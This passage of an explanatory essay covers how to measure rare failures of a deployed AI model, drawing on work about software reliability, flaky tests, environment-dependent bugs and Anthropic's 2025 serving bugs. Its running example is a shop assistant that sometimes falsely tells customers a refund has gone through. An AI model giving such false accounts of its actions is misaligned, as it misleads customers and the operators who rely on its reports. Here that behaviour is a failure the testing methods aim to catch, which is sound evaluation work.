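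Both methods need access that the shop may not have. Angell and colleagues need the model's weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues need the full token probabilities from two versions of the model. Both groups ran their experiments on small models and short, single answers, so it is unclear how well the methods would work for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) is aimed at agents and alters the model's parameters directly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and devotes more of the budget to partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

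Stratified sampling needs no access to the model's internals. The team divides deployed conversations into groups, called strata, tests each group separately and weights the results by the group's share of real use. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares ways of choosing tests for models that write code, gives the estimate as

Σ (Nₚ/N) × (sₚ/nₚ)

where Nₚ/N is the share of group p in use, nₚ is the number of tests in it and sₚ is the number of failures.

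This would help the shop if, as in the earlier example, one conversation in twenty is a long argument with a 1% chance of failure and the rest hardly ever fail. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 50 long arguments and have a 60% chance of containing no failures. If the team instead tests 500 conversations of each kind, it can expect five failures among the arguments, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. Five failures would give an estimate of 0.05 × 5/500, or one in 2,000, which is close to the true rate.

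Stratifying depends on the team guessing correctly where the failures are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that strata help little when they are only weakly related to the errors. Such strata can even raise the limit. With only 500 clean runs on polite conversations, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 0.6% in them, so these conversations alone could bring the rate of false refunds to 0.57% of all conversations. A random sample of 1,000 clean runs would have kept the overall limit at 0.3%.

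### Could testing ever be enough?

Engineers had this argument about ordinary software long before language models. Aircraft designers may require a computer to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure such a rate. A failure would take about ten billion hours on average, which is 1.14 million years of testing with one machine or 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten machines.

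One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program, whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But the later bugs are so rare that just finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

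The shop might also add redundancy by having a second model check each refund message. If each model misses one false refund in 1,000 and they fail independently, both should miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish this independence at the failure rates that matter. The same confusing conversation could easily cause both models to fail.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test run takes a tenth of a second, the full set of runs takes 1.3 years. Language models partly fit this exception, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But someone or something also has to judge every answer, which they warn often takes longer than producing it. The tests also have to resemble real use. To show that false refunds occur in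 fewer than one conversation in a billion, the shop would need three billion clean runs on different, realistic conversations, as many as it handles in a thousand years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability people demand of the most critical software is often beyond what anyone can demonstrate, even where the software might achieve it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

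The main reply is that tests are not the only evidence. The rule of three ignores everything the team knew beforehand, such as how the software works and how carefully its developers checked it. Suppose the shop adds a small program that blocks any refund message unless the database holds a matching refund. After studying the code, the team is 90% sure that it has no faults. If there is a fault, the team expects it to show up once in 10,000 conversations. The chance of 30,000 clean runs is then 1 if the program is sound and about 0.05 if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a fault falls from 10% to

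(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.6%

If the program has no faults, it will never fail, however many conversations it has. No number of clean runs could support the conclusion that it will never fail unless someone also studied the code. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to test a theory of this kind, which starts from an assessor's confidence that the software has no faults.

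The strength of this argument depends on the basis for the 90% estimate. If the team had expected a fault to show up only once in a billion conversations, the clean runs would have left the probability that a fault exists at almost exactly 10%. The prior judgment can also be wrong. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be mistaken. The reasoning also works much better for the blocking program than for the language model, because engineers can read a short program line by line and check it against a specification. Nobody can yet do this with a large model's weights, and a model that samples its words has some chance of writing almost anything.

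The argument against testing also applies only to extreme requirements. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, maintains that measuring software reliability is feasible in at least some meaningful cases, though probably not all. The shop may be such a case. If it can tolerate 300 false refunds a year, it has to show a rate below one in 10,000, and 30,000 clean runs on realistic and varied conversations would be enough.

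## What have studies of flaky tests shown about rerunning?

Software teams dealt with failures that don't recur long before language models existed. Whenever programmers change a large program, a server runs automated tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything. Some of these tests, called flaky tests, pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed. When a test fails, teams usually rerun it, and if it passes, they treat the failure as noise.

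Teams differ in how many times they rerun a failing test. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google reran a failing test ten times and labeled it flaky if it passed even once. The web browser project Chromium allows five reruns, and SAP allows three for its database HANA.

Micco (2016), a Google engineer, reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that almost 16% of the company's tests had some flakiness and that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result. Of the changes from passing to failing, 84% involved a flaky test, so a team that assumed a new failure was noise would often have been right.

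Flaky tests have remained a problem, but the later figures count different things, so they don't show a trend. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) cites a report from GitHub that one in eleven code changes in 2020 had at least one failed build caused by a flaky test. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites research on OpenStack, a cloud computing project, where developers repeated builds in 55% of code reviews and 42% of the repeats changed the result. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) reports that each of 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds from 2022 contained at least one flaky test.

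### What makes a test flaky

Many flaky tests don't wait properly for something to finish. Luo and colleagues describe a test for the database HBase that started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. If the server took longer, the test failed. The developers fixed it by making the test wait up to three minutes for the server's answer.

Concurrency errors can occur when two parts of a program run at once. Suppose each part adds one to a counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, the counter ends at 6 instead of 7.

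The order of the tests can matter too. One test may leave behind a file that makes a later test fail, or open a database connection that a later test needs.

*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021) describes two more causes, network delays and randomness. One test requested the coordinates of an address from an online service and failed if the network took more than ten seconds. Another shuffled a deck of cards and checked that the top card had changed. That test fails one time in 52, because a fair shuffle of 52 cards leaves the same card on top that often.

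Researchers disagree about which causes are most common. Luo and colleagues searched the histories of projects at the Apache Software Foundation for changes whose descriptions contained "intermit" or "flak". They inspected 201 likely fixes and could classify 161, of which only 19 concerned test order. Gruber and colleagues instead ran the tests of 22,352 Python projects many times. Test order accounted for 59% of the flaky tests they found, and faults in the test infrastructure, such as a package that failed to install, for another 28%. They classified a sample of 100 from the remaining 13% by hand. With order and infrastructure set aside, the main causes compare as follows:

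| Cause | Fixes that Luo and colleagues studied | Tests that Gruber and colleagues reran |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 52% | 3% |
| Concurrency | 23% | 3% |
| Network | 7% | 42% |
| Randomness | 3% | 37% |

Part of the difference comes from the software. Many of the Apache projects are servers that do several things at once, while Python is popular for scientific work and for programs that call web services. The methods also differ. A study of fixes includes only problems that someone noticed, repaired and described in words the researchers searched for. It will also miss most infrastructure faults, because the repair lies outside the project's code. A study of reruns includes tests that nobody has repaired, and it may run them in orders that the project never uses.

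Gruber and Fraser (2022), in *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers*, raise the same concern about counting fixes. But the 335 developers they surveyed named concurrency as the most frequent cause, followed by test order and waiting. This ranking is closer to the pattern in the fixes. In the most recent industrial study, *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) had three language models classify 559 reports of fixed flaky tests in SAP HANA. Concurrency was again the most frequent cause, at 23% of the reports, and only three reports concerned the network.

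A team that bases a model's tests on a list of past incidents faces a similar bias, because the list contains only the failures that somebody noticed and reported.

### Rerunning a failure and rerunning a pass

Gruber and colleagues ran each project's tests 200 times in the same order and 200 times in random order. Of 876,186 tests, 7,571 (0.86%) both passed and failed. The researchers then used each test's pass and failure rates to work out how many runs would expose it. If a test fails with probability f and otherwise passes, the chance that n runs include at least one of each result is

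1 − (1 − f)^n − f^n

Take a test that fails 2% of the time. If it has just failed, a single rerun has a 98% chance of passing, which shows that the test is flaky. If it has just passed, it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Most of the flaky tests in the study passed far more often than they failed, so the number of runs depended heavily on the question:

| Aim | Tests that are flaky in a fixed order | Tests that are flaky only when the order changes |
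|---|---|---|
| See a typical failing test pass, with 95% confidence | 1 | 3 |
| See a typical flaky test both pass and fail, with 95% confidence | 170 | 31 |
| Find 80% of the flaky tests, on average | 110 | 49 |
| Find 80% of the flaky tests, with 95% confidence | 472 | 209 |

With only ten runs, a team should expect to find at most a third of the tests that are flaky in a fixed order.

The common practice of rerunning a failed test a few times works well for finding out whether the test can also pass. But the shop's runs before release are clean, and the team needs far more of them to find out whether the model can also fail.

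Even 170 runs may not be enough, because that number is a median and half of the tests in that group needed more. The calculation also covers only tests that proved flaky within the study's own runs, so it can miss tests that fail more rarely. Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, ran test suites from Java projects 4,000 times each, and some tests failed only about once.

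### Failures that need a different order

Rerunning tests in the same order can't reveal a failure that occurs only in another order. Suppose test A leaves behind a file that makes test B fail. If the suite always runs B first, B will pass every time. If the suite shuffles its tests, A runs first half the time, so five runs have a 97% chance of exposing the problem.

Real cases are usually harder to find than this one. Judging by the 31 random orders in the table, the rarer result of a typical order-dependent test appeared in about one in eleven orders.

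The order in which tests run can also change how often a test fails. Lam and colleagues describe a test that had to start a server and get its answer within 1.5 seconds. It failed 39.1% of the time when it ran alone and 10.9% of the time as part of its suite. Across different orders of the suite, its failure rate ranged from 0% to 20.1%. Some other tests triggered a compiler that made the server start faster, so the test usually passed if it ran after them. An engineer who reran the suite only in the most favorable order could have concluded that the test was reliable.

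Lam and colleagues therefore recommend running tests in many different orders a few times each, rather than in a few orders many times each. Teams can also vary conditions other than order. Practitioners interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) asked for tools that rerun tests under different system configurations.

The shop could make the same mistake by restoring a fresh copy of its database before every test conversation. This makes the runs easy to compare, but it hides any failure that depends on what an earlier conversation left behind, such as a half-finished refund. The team could run another 100,000 conversations this way and never see such a failure. The team would do better to run some conversations one after another on the same copy.

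### Failures that come together

The calculations so far assume that each run is independent. Gruber and colleagues had to remove many tests before they could make that assumption. They had split their 200 runs in each order into ten batches of 20, with several hours between batches. For 2,158 tests, the result changed between batches but never within one. If an engineer had rerun such a test 20 times right after it failed, it would probably have failed every time, and the failure would have looked like a real fault. Twenty reruns right after a pass would probably have passed too, and the engineer would have learned little from them.

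Different tests can also fail together. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) used records of 10,000 runs of each test suite from 24 Java projects, which had 810 flaky tests in total. They grouped tests from the same project that tended to fail in the same runs. They found 45 clusters, averaging 13.5 tests each, which together included 75% of the flaky tests. In one cluster, two login tests failed in exactly the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time because a server had refused the connection.

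Network problems caused 25 of the clusters, and 14 involved an outside service or library. Only ten of the 22 projects with flaky tests had any clusters. At SAP, Berndt and colleagues found that 127 of the 559 reports covered more than one test, and one report covered 23. Concurrency was the most common cause of these shared failures, at 35%.

Clustering makes both failures and clean runs harder to interpret. If 113 tests fail because of the same network fault, as could happen in the largest cluster that Parry and colleagues found, the team has one problem to fix. If all 113 pass while the network is working, the team has checked them under only one set of network conditions. Here too, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of runs, but the cause is a shared environment. A thousand test conversations that the shop runs within an hour might all miss a fault that appears only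 when the payment provider is slow. Spreading them over two weeks would cost little more and cover more conditions.

### Real faults that look like noise

A test failure that disappears on a second run is intermittent, but not necessarily harmless. Of the flaky-test fixes that Luo and colleagues studied, 24% changed the program itself, and 94% of those repaired a real bug that users might have encountered.

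At SAP, Berndt and colleagues traced only 36 of the 559 reports (6%) to defects in the application. This is probably an undercount because each report received a single label, so a report caused by a concurrency bug in the database itself could have been labeled as concurrency instead.

Haben and colleagues measured how often Chromium would miss real faults if it ignored flaky tests. They counted a failure as a real fault if the test also failed all its reruns in that build. During the nine months, 2,343 tests revealed at least one fault, and 897 of them (38.3%) were flaky in at least one other build. Real faults appeared in 2,415 builds. In 1,766 of those (73%), every test that revealed a fault had a history of flakiness, so a team that ignored such tests would have had no other warning.

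They also trained a program to recognize flaky tests from the words in the test's code. When it called a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but it also gave that label to 76.2% of the failures that came from real faults. Its flaky labels were still usually right because flaky failures outnumbered the others by about 94 to 1. A rule that called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time and missed every fault.

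These figures still leave out intermittent faults in the browser. If a bug crashes Chromium in one run out of ten, a test will fail six times in a row only once in a million attempts. If it fails at first, it will almost always pass on a rerun, and the system will label it flaky and let the build through. One test in the study checks that the browser can print an oversized image without crashing. It timed out on its first run and passed on its second. The developers found that the test used so much graphics memory that the graphics process sometimes crashed, which might also happen to someone printing a similar page.

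Micco writes that Google's engineers quite commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests because there were so many false alarms. Engineers could also mark a test as flaky, and it would then report a failure only after failing three times in a row. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (Gruber, Heine and colleagues, 2023) describes a company dashboard that automatically labels a test flaky if it has failed in the last 400 builds but never five times in a row.

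Gruber and Fraser asked developers how often they saw colleagues rerun failures without analyzing them, and how often they saw them rerun passes because they suspected a hidden bug. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), employees of the carmaker BMW averaged 2.54 for failures and 1.54 for passes. A more general group of developers averaged 1.89 and 2.00, so not everyone trusts a pass more than a failure.

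### Does the comparison hold for models?

Most of the results about sampling also apply to sandboxed runs of AI models. A few reruns can show that a failure is intermittent, but they can't show that an input is safe just because it hasn't failed. Runs under one set of conditions reveal little about behavior under others, and runs that share an environment can fail or pass together.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because variation in a language model's output is not by itself a sign of a fault. A flaky test has one correct outcome for a given version of the code, so if the result changes, something is wrong with the test, the program or the environment. Engineers can often remove the variation, for example by giving the card test a fixed shuffle. A language model is supposed to vary its output, and if it explains the refund policy in ten different ways, all ten may be correct.

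Some properties of the answer should never vary, though. However the model words its reply, it should not say that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. If it does this once in ten runs, that reply is still a failure, even if the other nine are correct. Rerunning until something passes measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs passes, but the shop needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k runs pass.

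If three of the shop's 1,000 test conversations produced a false refund but went well on a second run, the test would count as clean under Chromium's rule. The team should instead record three failures in 1,000, which would mean about 9,000 false refunds a year if the test conversations resemble the real ones. It may discard a failure if the transcript and logs show that the sandbox was at fault, for example because the copy of the database had not loaded. A clean rerun isn't enough to show this, since the second run could go well whether the sandbox or the model caused the first failure.

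## Why do some software failures appear only in production?

Programmers call the live system that customers use "production". Some programs pass all their tests but fail in production, and then work when an engineer repeats the customer's steps on a test machine. The program is the same in both places, but the test machine may be less busy, have more free disk space or have started more recently.

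### Bohrbugs, Mandelbugs and Heisenbugs

Engineers sort bugs by how easily they can reproduce the failure. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's orderly model of the atom, causes the same failure every time the program gets the same input. One release of the Apache web server, for example, failed whenever a browser sent it a very long web address.

A Mandelbug, named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, is a bug with such complicated triggers that its failures seem to come and go at random. *Reproducibility of environment-dependent software failures* (Cavezza, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2014) lists four sources of this complexity. The failure may come long after the fault that caused it, or it may depend on other software and hardware, on the timing of inputs or on the order of operations. *Fighting Bugs* (Grottke and Trivedi, 2007) points out that when a failure is delayed, repeating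 the last few steps before it may not reproduce it. Suppose a program damages a customer's record at nine and crashes at noon, when someone opens it. An engineer who repeats only the noon steps, with an undamaged record, sees no crash.

The word "Mandelbug" covers both failures that happen by chance and failures that depend on hidden conditions. The difference matters when planning reruns. If a program has a 5% chance of failing on every run, enough reruns on a test machine will show a failure. But if it fails only when the disk is full, rerunning it on a machine with an empty disk will never show the failure.

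A Heisenbug, named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, is a bug that disappears or changes when someone investigates it. The usual cause is the probe effect, in which measuring a program changes how it runs. Suppose the shop's software takes three milliseconds to save a refund, while another part of it takes two milliseconds to look the refund up. The lookup finishes too early and finds nothing. An engineer then adds a line that logs each lookup before it starts. Logging takes five milliseconds, so the refund is now always saved before the lookup starts. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book on programs that do several things at once, warns that adding such checks can easily make a bug less likely to appear. It recommends provoking the bug instead, for example by adding delays where two parts of the program compete or by giving the program more work.

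In this example, logging changes the program's timing, even though the program doesn't detect that it is being observed. Testers can also accidentally affect a language model. If they ask it to write out its reasoning so that they can follow it, they change the prompt, which may make the model more or less likely to fail.

### How common is each kind?

Computer scientists have counted these bugs several times, with very different results. The most striking figure comes from *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985). Gray worked at Tandem, which made computers that keep running when a part fails. Tandem's software used pairs of processes. If one detected an error, it stopped, and its partner took over and retried the operation. Gray examined the error logs of one such program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the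 partner. Gray called that one a Bohrbug and the other 131 Heisenbugs, meaning bugs that go away on a retry. Later researchers mostly call these Mandelbugs and keep "Heisenbug" for bugs that change under observation.

(The same paper has a better-known survey of 166 failures on more than 2,000 Tandem systems over seven months. It sorts them by causes such as maintenance, hardware and software, so it doesn't measure how many bugs go away on a retry.)

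Gray argued that reviews, testing and months of use remove the bugs that cause a failure every time, so those left in mature software mostly appear only in rare cases. But users' bug reports from the late 1990s for three open-source programs (Apache, the GNOME desktop and the database MySQL) showed nearly the opposite. Of 139 serious bugs, 113 (81%) always occurred if the user made the same requests. Another 14 depended on a condition that would probably still be there on a retry, such as a full disk. Only 12 depended on something fleeting, such as the exact timing of two events.

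Spacecraft software falls in between. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, studied the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. According to *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021), they found that 61.4% of 520 faults were Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs. The Mandelbugs include the 4.4% of all faults that were aging-related, meaning that failures can become more likely the longer the program runs. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, estimated that Mandelbugs made up 20% to 40% of the bugs in a commercial product. Cavezza and colleagues read 568 closed failure reports for a later version of MySQL and judged that 82 of the failures depended on the environment.

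| Software | Basis of the count | Share that depends on more than the input |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem's spooler | 132 faults in error logs | 99% |
| 18 NASA missions | 520 faults in on-board software | 36.5% |
| A commercial product | Bugs found in use | About 20–40% |
| Apache, GNOME and MySQL | 139 serious bugs in users' reports | 19% |
| MySQL 5.1 | 568 closed failure reports | 14% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers sorted the bugs. If a program fails because the disk is full, an immediate retry on the same machine will fail too, so the bug would be a Bohrbug under Gray's method. In the open-source count, the same bug belongs with those that depend on the environment.

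A successful retry can also make a bug look more fleeting than it is. In later data on Tandem's operating system, process pairs recovered from 82% of software faults. But in many of those cases, the backup process had started from a different internal state or never repeated the task that failed, and some faults affected only the backup. Excluding those cases, only 29% of the faults were fleeting.

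The counts also use different units. A bug that occurs fifty times may count fifty times in an error log, which records each fault as it happens, but only once in a list of distinct bugs. And users may not bother to report a failure they can't repeat, which would make repeatable bugs (Bohrbugs) look more common in bug reports than they are.

Gray's expectation about mature software hasn't clearly held up either. In the product Chillarege studied, the share of Mandelbugs seemed to fall as the product aged, although Chillarege warns against generalizing from one case. In Apache and MySQL, the mix stayed about the same from release to release, perhaps because new features kept adding ordinary bugs.

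Even an accurate share for each type of bug wouldn't show which type does the most harm. Word Spy's dictionary entry *Bohrbug* quotes a 1997 paper on network failures in which Wang and colleagues reported that rarely triggered Bohrbugs had caused many of the extensive outages. In their extreme example, Heisenbugs are 99% of the faults but cause 1% of the downtime, because a retry gets past them. A Bohrbug that needs an unusual input can go undetected through years of testing and then stop every machine that receives that input, including the backups.

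### Trying to make a failure happen again

Cavezza and colleagues tested whether they could reproduce environment-dependent failures by controlling the environment. They chose seven of the 82 MySQL failures and, on a test server, ran the known steps for triggering each one. They set memory use, disk activity and the number of simultaneous users to either low or high, which gave eight combinations. They ran each failure's steps ten times in every combination, for 80 runs per failure.

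Two of the seven failures occurred in all 80 runs and two in none. The other three occurred in some runs, and for each of them one condition seemed to matter most:

| MySQL failure | Condition | Failures when low | Failures when high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38691 | Disk activity | 26 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| 42419 | Disk activity | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 46539 | Simultaneous users | 30 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

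The researchers can explain some of these effects. In failure 38691, MySQL cleans up incorrectly after failing to get a lock on a table, and a busy disk makes that more likely. Failure 42419 had looked random, but when the researchers did another 20 runs with a busy disk, it occurred every time.

The result for simultaneous users is weaker. Cavezza and colleagues made nine comparisons, and if none of the conditions had mattered, chance alone could have produced a difference that large in at least one of them about a fifth of the time. They also had trouble holding memory use steady, so they may have missed any effect it had.

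These seven failures were unusually easy to study. The researchers dropped 20 of the original 82 because the report gave no clear steps to reproduce the failure, 12 because they couldn't find the right version of MySQL, and 18 because they couldn't reliably detect the failure. Even so, two of the seven never appeared. By the rule of three, the failure rate for each of those two is below about 4%, but that estimate applies only to the environments the researchers created. The original users' environments presumably met some other condition that nobody wrote down.

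Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014), in *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, looked at what happens to such cases in ordinary development. They collected 188,319 bug reports from five open-source projects and one company. Developers had marked 17% of the reports as non-reproducible at some point. The share was 28% for the Firefox web browser and 4% for the company. The researchers then read 1,643 of these reports to find out why the developers had failed:

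| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Another change had already fixed the bug | 45% |
| The developer's environment differed from the user's | 24% |
| The report gave too little information | 14% |
| The user expected the program to do something else | 12% |
| The failure was intermittent | 3% |
| Other | 2% |

Differences in environment were eight times as common as intermittent failures. One Firefox user thought a bug had gone away, then discovered that the operating system had started loading a networking module automatically. Without the module, the bug was still there. Another user removed all the browser's extensions, reinstalled them and had no more trouble. The review *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) argues that many failures can't be fixed by changing the source code alone, because they come from the state of the environment.

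Developers later marked only 3% of the non-reproducible reports as fixed. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues read 120 of those and found that about two thirds had led to a code change after someone reproduced the bug, so this happened with only about 2% of all the non-reproducible reports. In nearly half of the reports they classified, the bug had been real and another change had removed it, so the other 98% were not all false alarms. At the company, which had more reason to pursue each report, 17% were later marked as fixed.

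The shop's engineer, who has a screenshot of a false refund and twenty clean reruns, is in the same position as these developers. Their experience suggests that the engineer should suspect a difference in environment well before attributing the failure to chance. Chance is, however, a more plausible explanation for a language model than for a web browser.

### A failure that takes 20 hours to develop

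On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* cites the battery's software fault as a typical aging-related bug.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started, then multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly repeating digits, as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer kept 23 binary places and dropped the rest:

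0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, stored as 838,860
error per tick = 0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

After 100 hours, the error had grown to a third of a second:

100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks
3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

After the radar first detected a missile, the software calculated where it should be next and searched only around that point. A Scud travels at about 1,700 meters per second, so an error of 0.34 seconds corresponds to almost 600 meters. The calculation depended on the time between two radar sightings. The errors would have nearly canceled if the whole program had used the same slightly slow clock, but programmers had earlier introduced a more accurate conversion in only some parts of the code.

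| Time since the last restart | Clock error | Distance a Scud travels in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 seconds | 6 meters |
| 8 hours | 0.027 seconds | 47 meters |
| 20 hours | 0.069 seconds | 117 meters |
| 100 hours | 0.34 seconds | 580 meters |

The system was in danger of missing its target after about 20 hours of continuous use. Suppose testers had run it 1,000 times for one hour each, restarting it before every run. The clock error would never have exceeded 0.0034 seconds, and no run would have failed. By the rule of three, the testers could have correctly concluded that fewer than 0.3% of one-hour runs fail. But they could not have inferred how the system would behave in its twentieth hour, even after 1,000 hours of testing in total. A single 24-hour run would have been more useful than all 1,000 tests because it would have included the hours when the system was at risk.

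This fault is deterministic, so the clock error after 100 hours is the same every time. It looks unpredictable only to someone who records the inputs but not the time since the last restart. Restarting the system resets the error to zero, so a tester who restarts before each run, which is normally good practice, removes the condition that causes the failure.

Some failures take far longer to develop than any test could last. Aerospace America reports that the Voyager 1 spacecraft, launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data in 2023 because one bit in a memory chip had become stuck. This was a hardware fault, although engineers worked around it by sending new software.

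The shop's assistant could have a similar problem if its harness keeps notes between conversations. Tests that start with empty notes, like tests that start with a fresh database, can't show the effect of three months of use.

### Would simple tests have been enough?

Good evidence suggests that most production failures have ordinary causes. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines. Almost all of the failures could be reproduced on three or fewer machines, though such systems may run on thousands. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures, which caused outages or lost data for most users. The open-source bug reports from the 1990s are consistent with this, since four fifths of those bugs needed only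 the right requests to appear.

Once someone knows the cause of a failure, a small test is usually enough to repeat it. Developers have trouble reproducing failures because they first have to find the right test among all the possible ones. Yuan and colleagues found that failures typically needed several events in a particular order. Suppose a system handles 50 kinds of event, and one sequence of three makes it fail. An engineer who can read the sequence in a log needs one test, but a tester who doesn't know it has 125,000 sequences to choose from, and by the rule of three would need about 375,000 random tries for a 95% chance of hitting it.

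Studies of failures with known causes also leave out the hardest cases, because a researcher can't say how many machines it takes to reproduce a failure that nobody has explained. Most such studies would also omit reports without usable steps for reproducing the failure, which Cavezza and colleagues had to drop.

The finding about error handling is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because a tester doesn't have to guess which error will occur in production. They can go through the errors that the program is supposed to handle and cause each one on purpose. In the shop's case, the team could run a few easy tests that make the refund tool time out, reject a request, or report success for the wrong amount, and see what the assistant tells the customer.

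The method works only for errors that somebody has thought of. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 aerospace software incidents from 1962 to 2023. In 40% of them the problem was missing code, which includes missing requirements and situations that the developers hadn't anticipated. Developers who didn't foresee a situation are unlikely to have written a test for it. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) likewise concludes that better testing before release can remove many faults but not all.

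Reproducing a language model's failure may also take many runs, because a model that samples its words may fail only occasionally even under exactly the right conditions. When Cavezza and colleagues found the right disk activity for failure 42419, MySQL failed every time, so a few runs were enough to confirm it. But if a refund timeout raises a model's chance of a false confirmation from almost nothing to one in 200, an engineer who correctly suspects the timeout and recreates it will need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Twenty clean runs could persuade the engineer to drop the correct explanation.

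## How do serving, settings and conversation change a model's behavior after release?

After a company releases a model, it usually leaves the weights alone but keeps moving requests between servers, adjusting default settings and editing the system prompt. Customers also talk to the model in ways the testers may not have tried. Any of these can change the model's answers even though the weights are the same as in the sandbox.

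### Three bugs on Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models.

From August 5, a bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share began to rise after August 29, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous message, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,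 had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

On August 25, a misconfiguration on another group of servers began to corrupt the output. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question could have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. Before drawing a token, the software finds the most likely candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that it sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was 0. (In the earlier example, losing "all" would leave "the" as the most likely next word, at 59%.) Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.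 In late August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes.

This bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway.

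Anthropic's normal checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small "canary" group of users, caught none of this in time. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still reach a correct answer. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made them look like random variation.

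Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a misrouted request scored 20 points lower on a benchmark, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by only 0.16 points. With the run-to-run spread used earlier, detecting a one-point change takes 36 runs of each version, and detecting this smaller change would take about 1,400. In the worst hour, the average would have fallen by 3.2 points, and four runs of each version would have been enough, but only if they had gone through the same faulty routing as users' requests. A test that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing error. Anthropic said that it would start running evaluations continuously on its production systems.

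### Other software and other hosts

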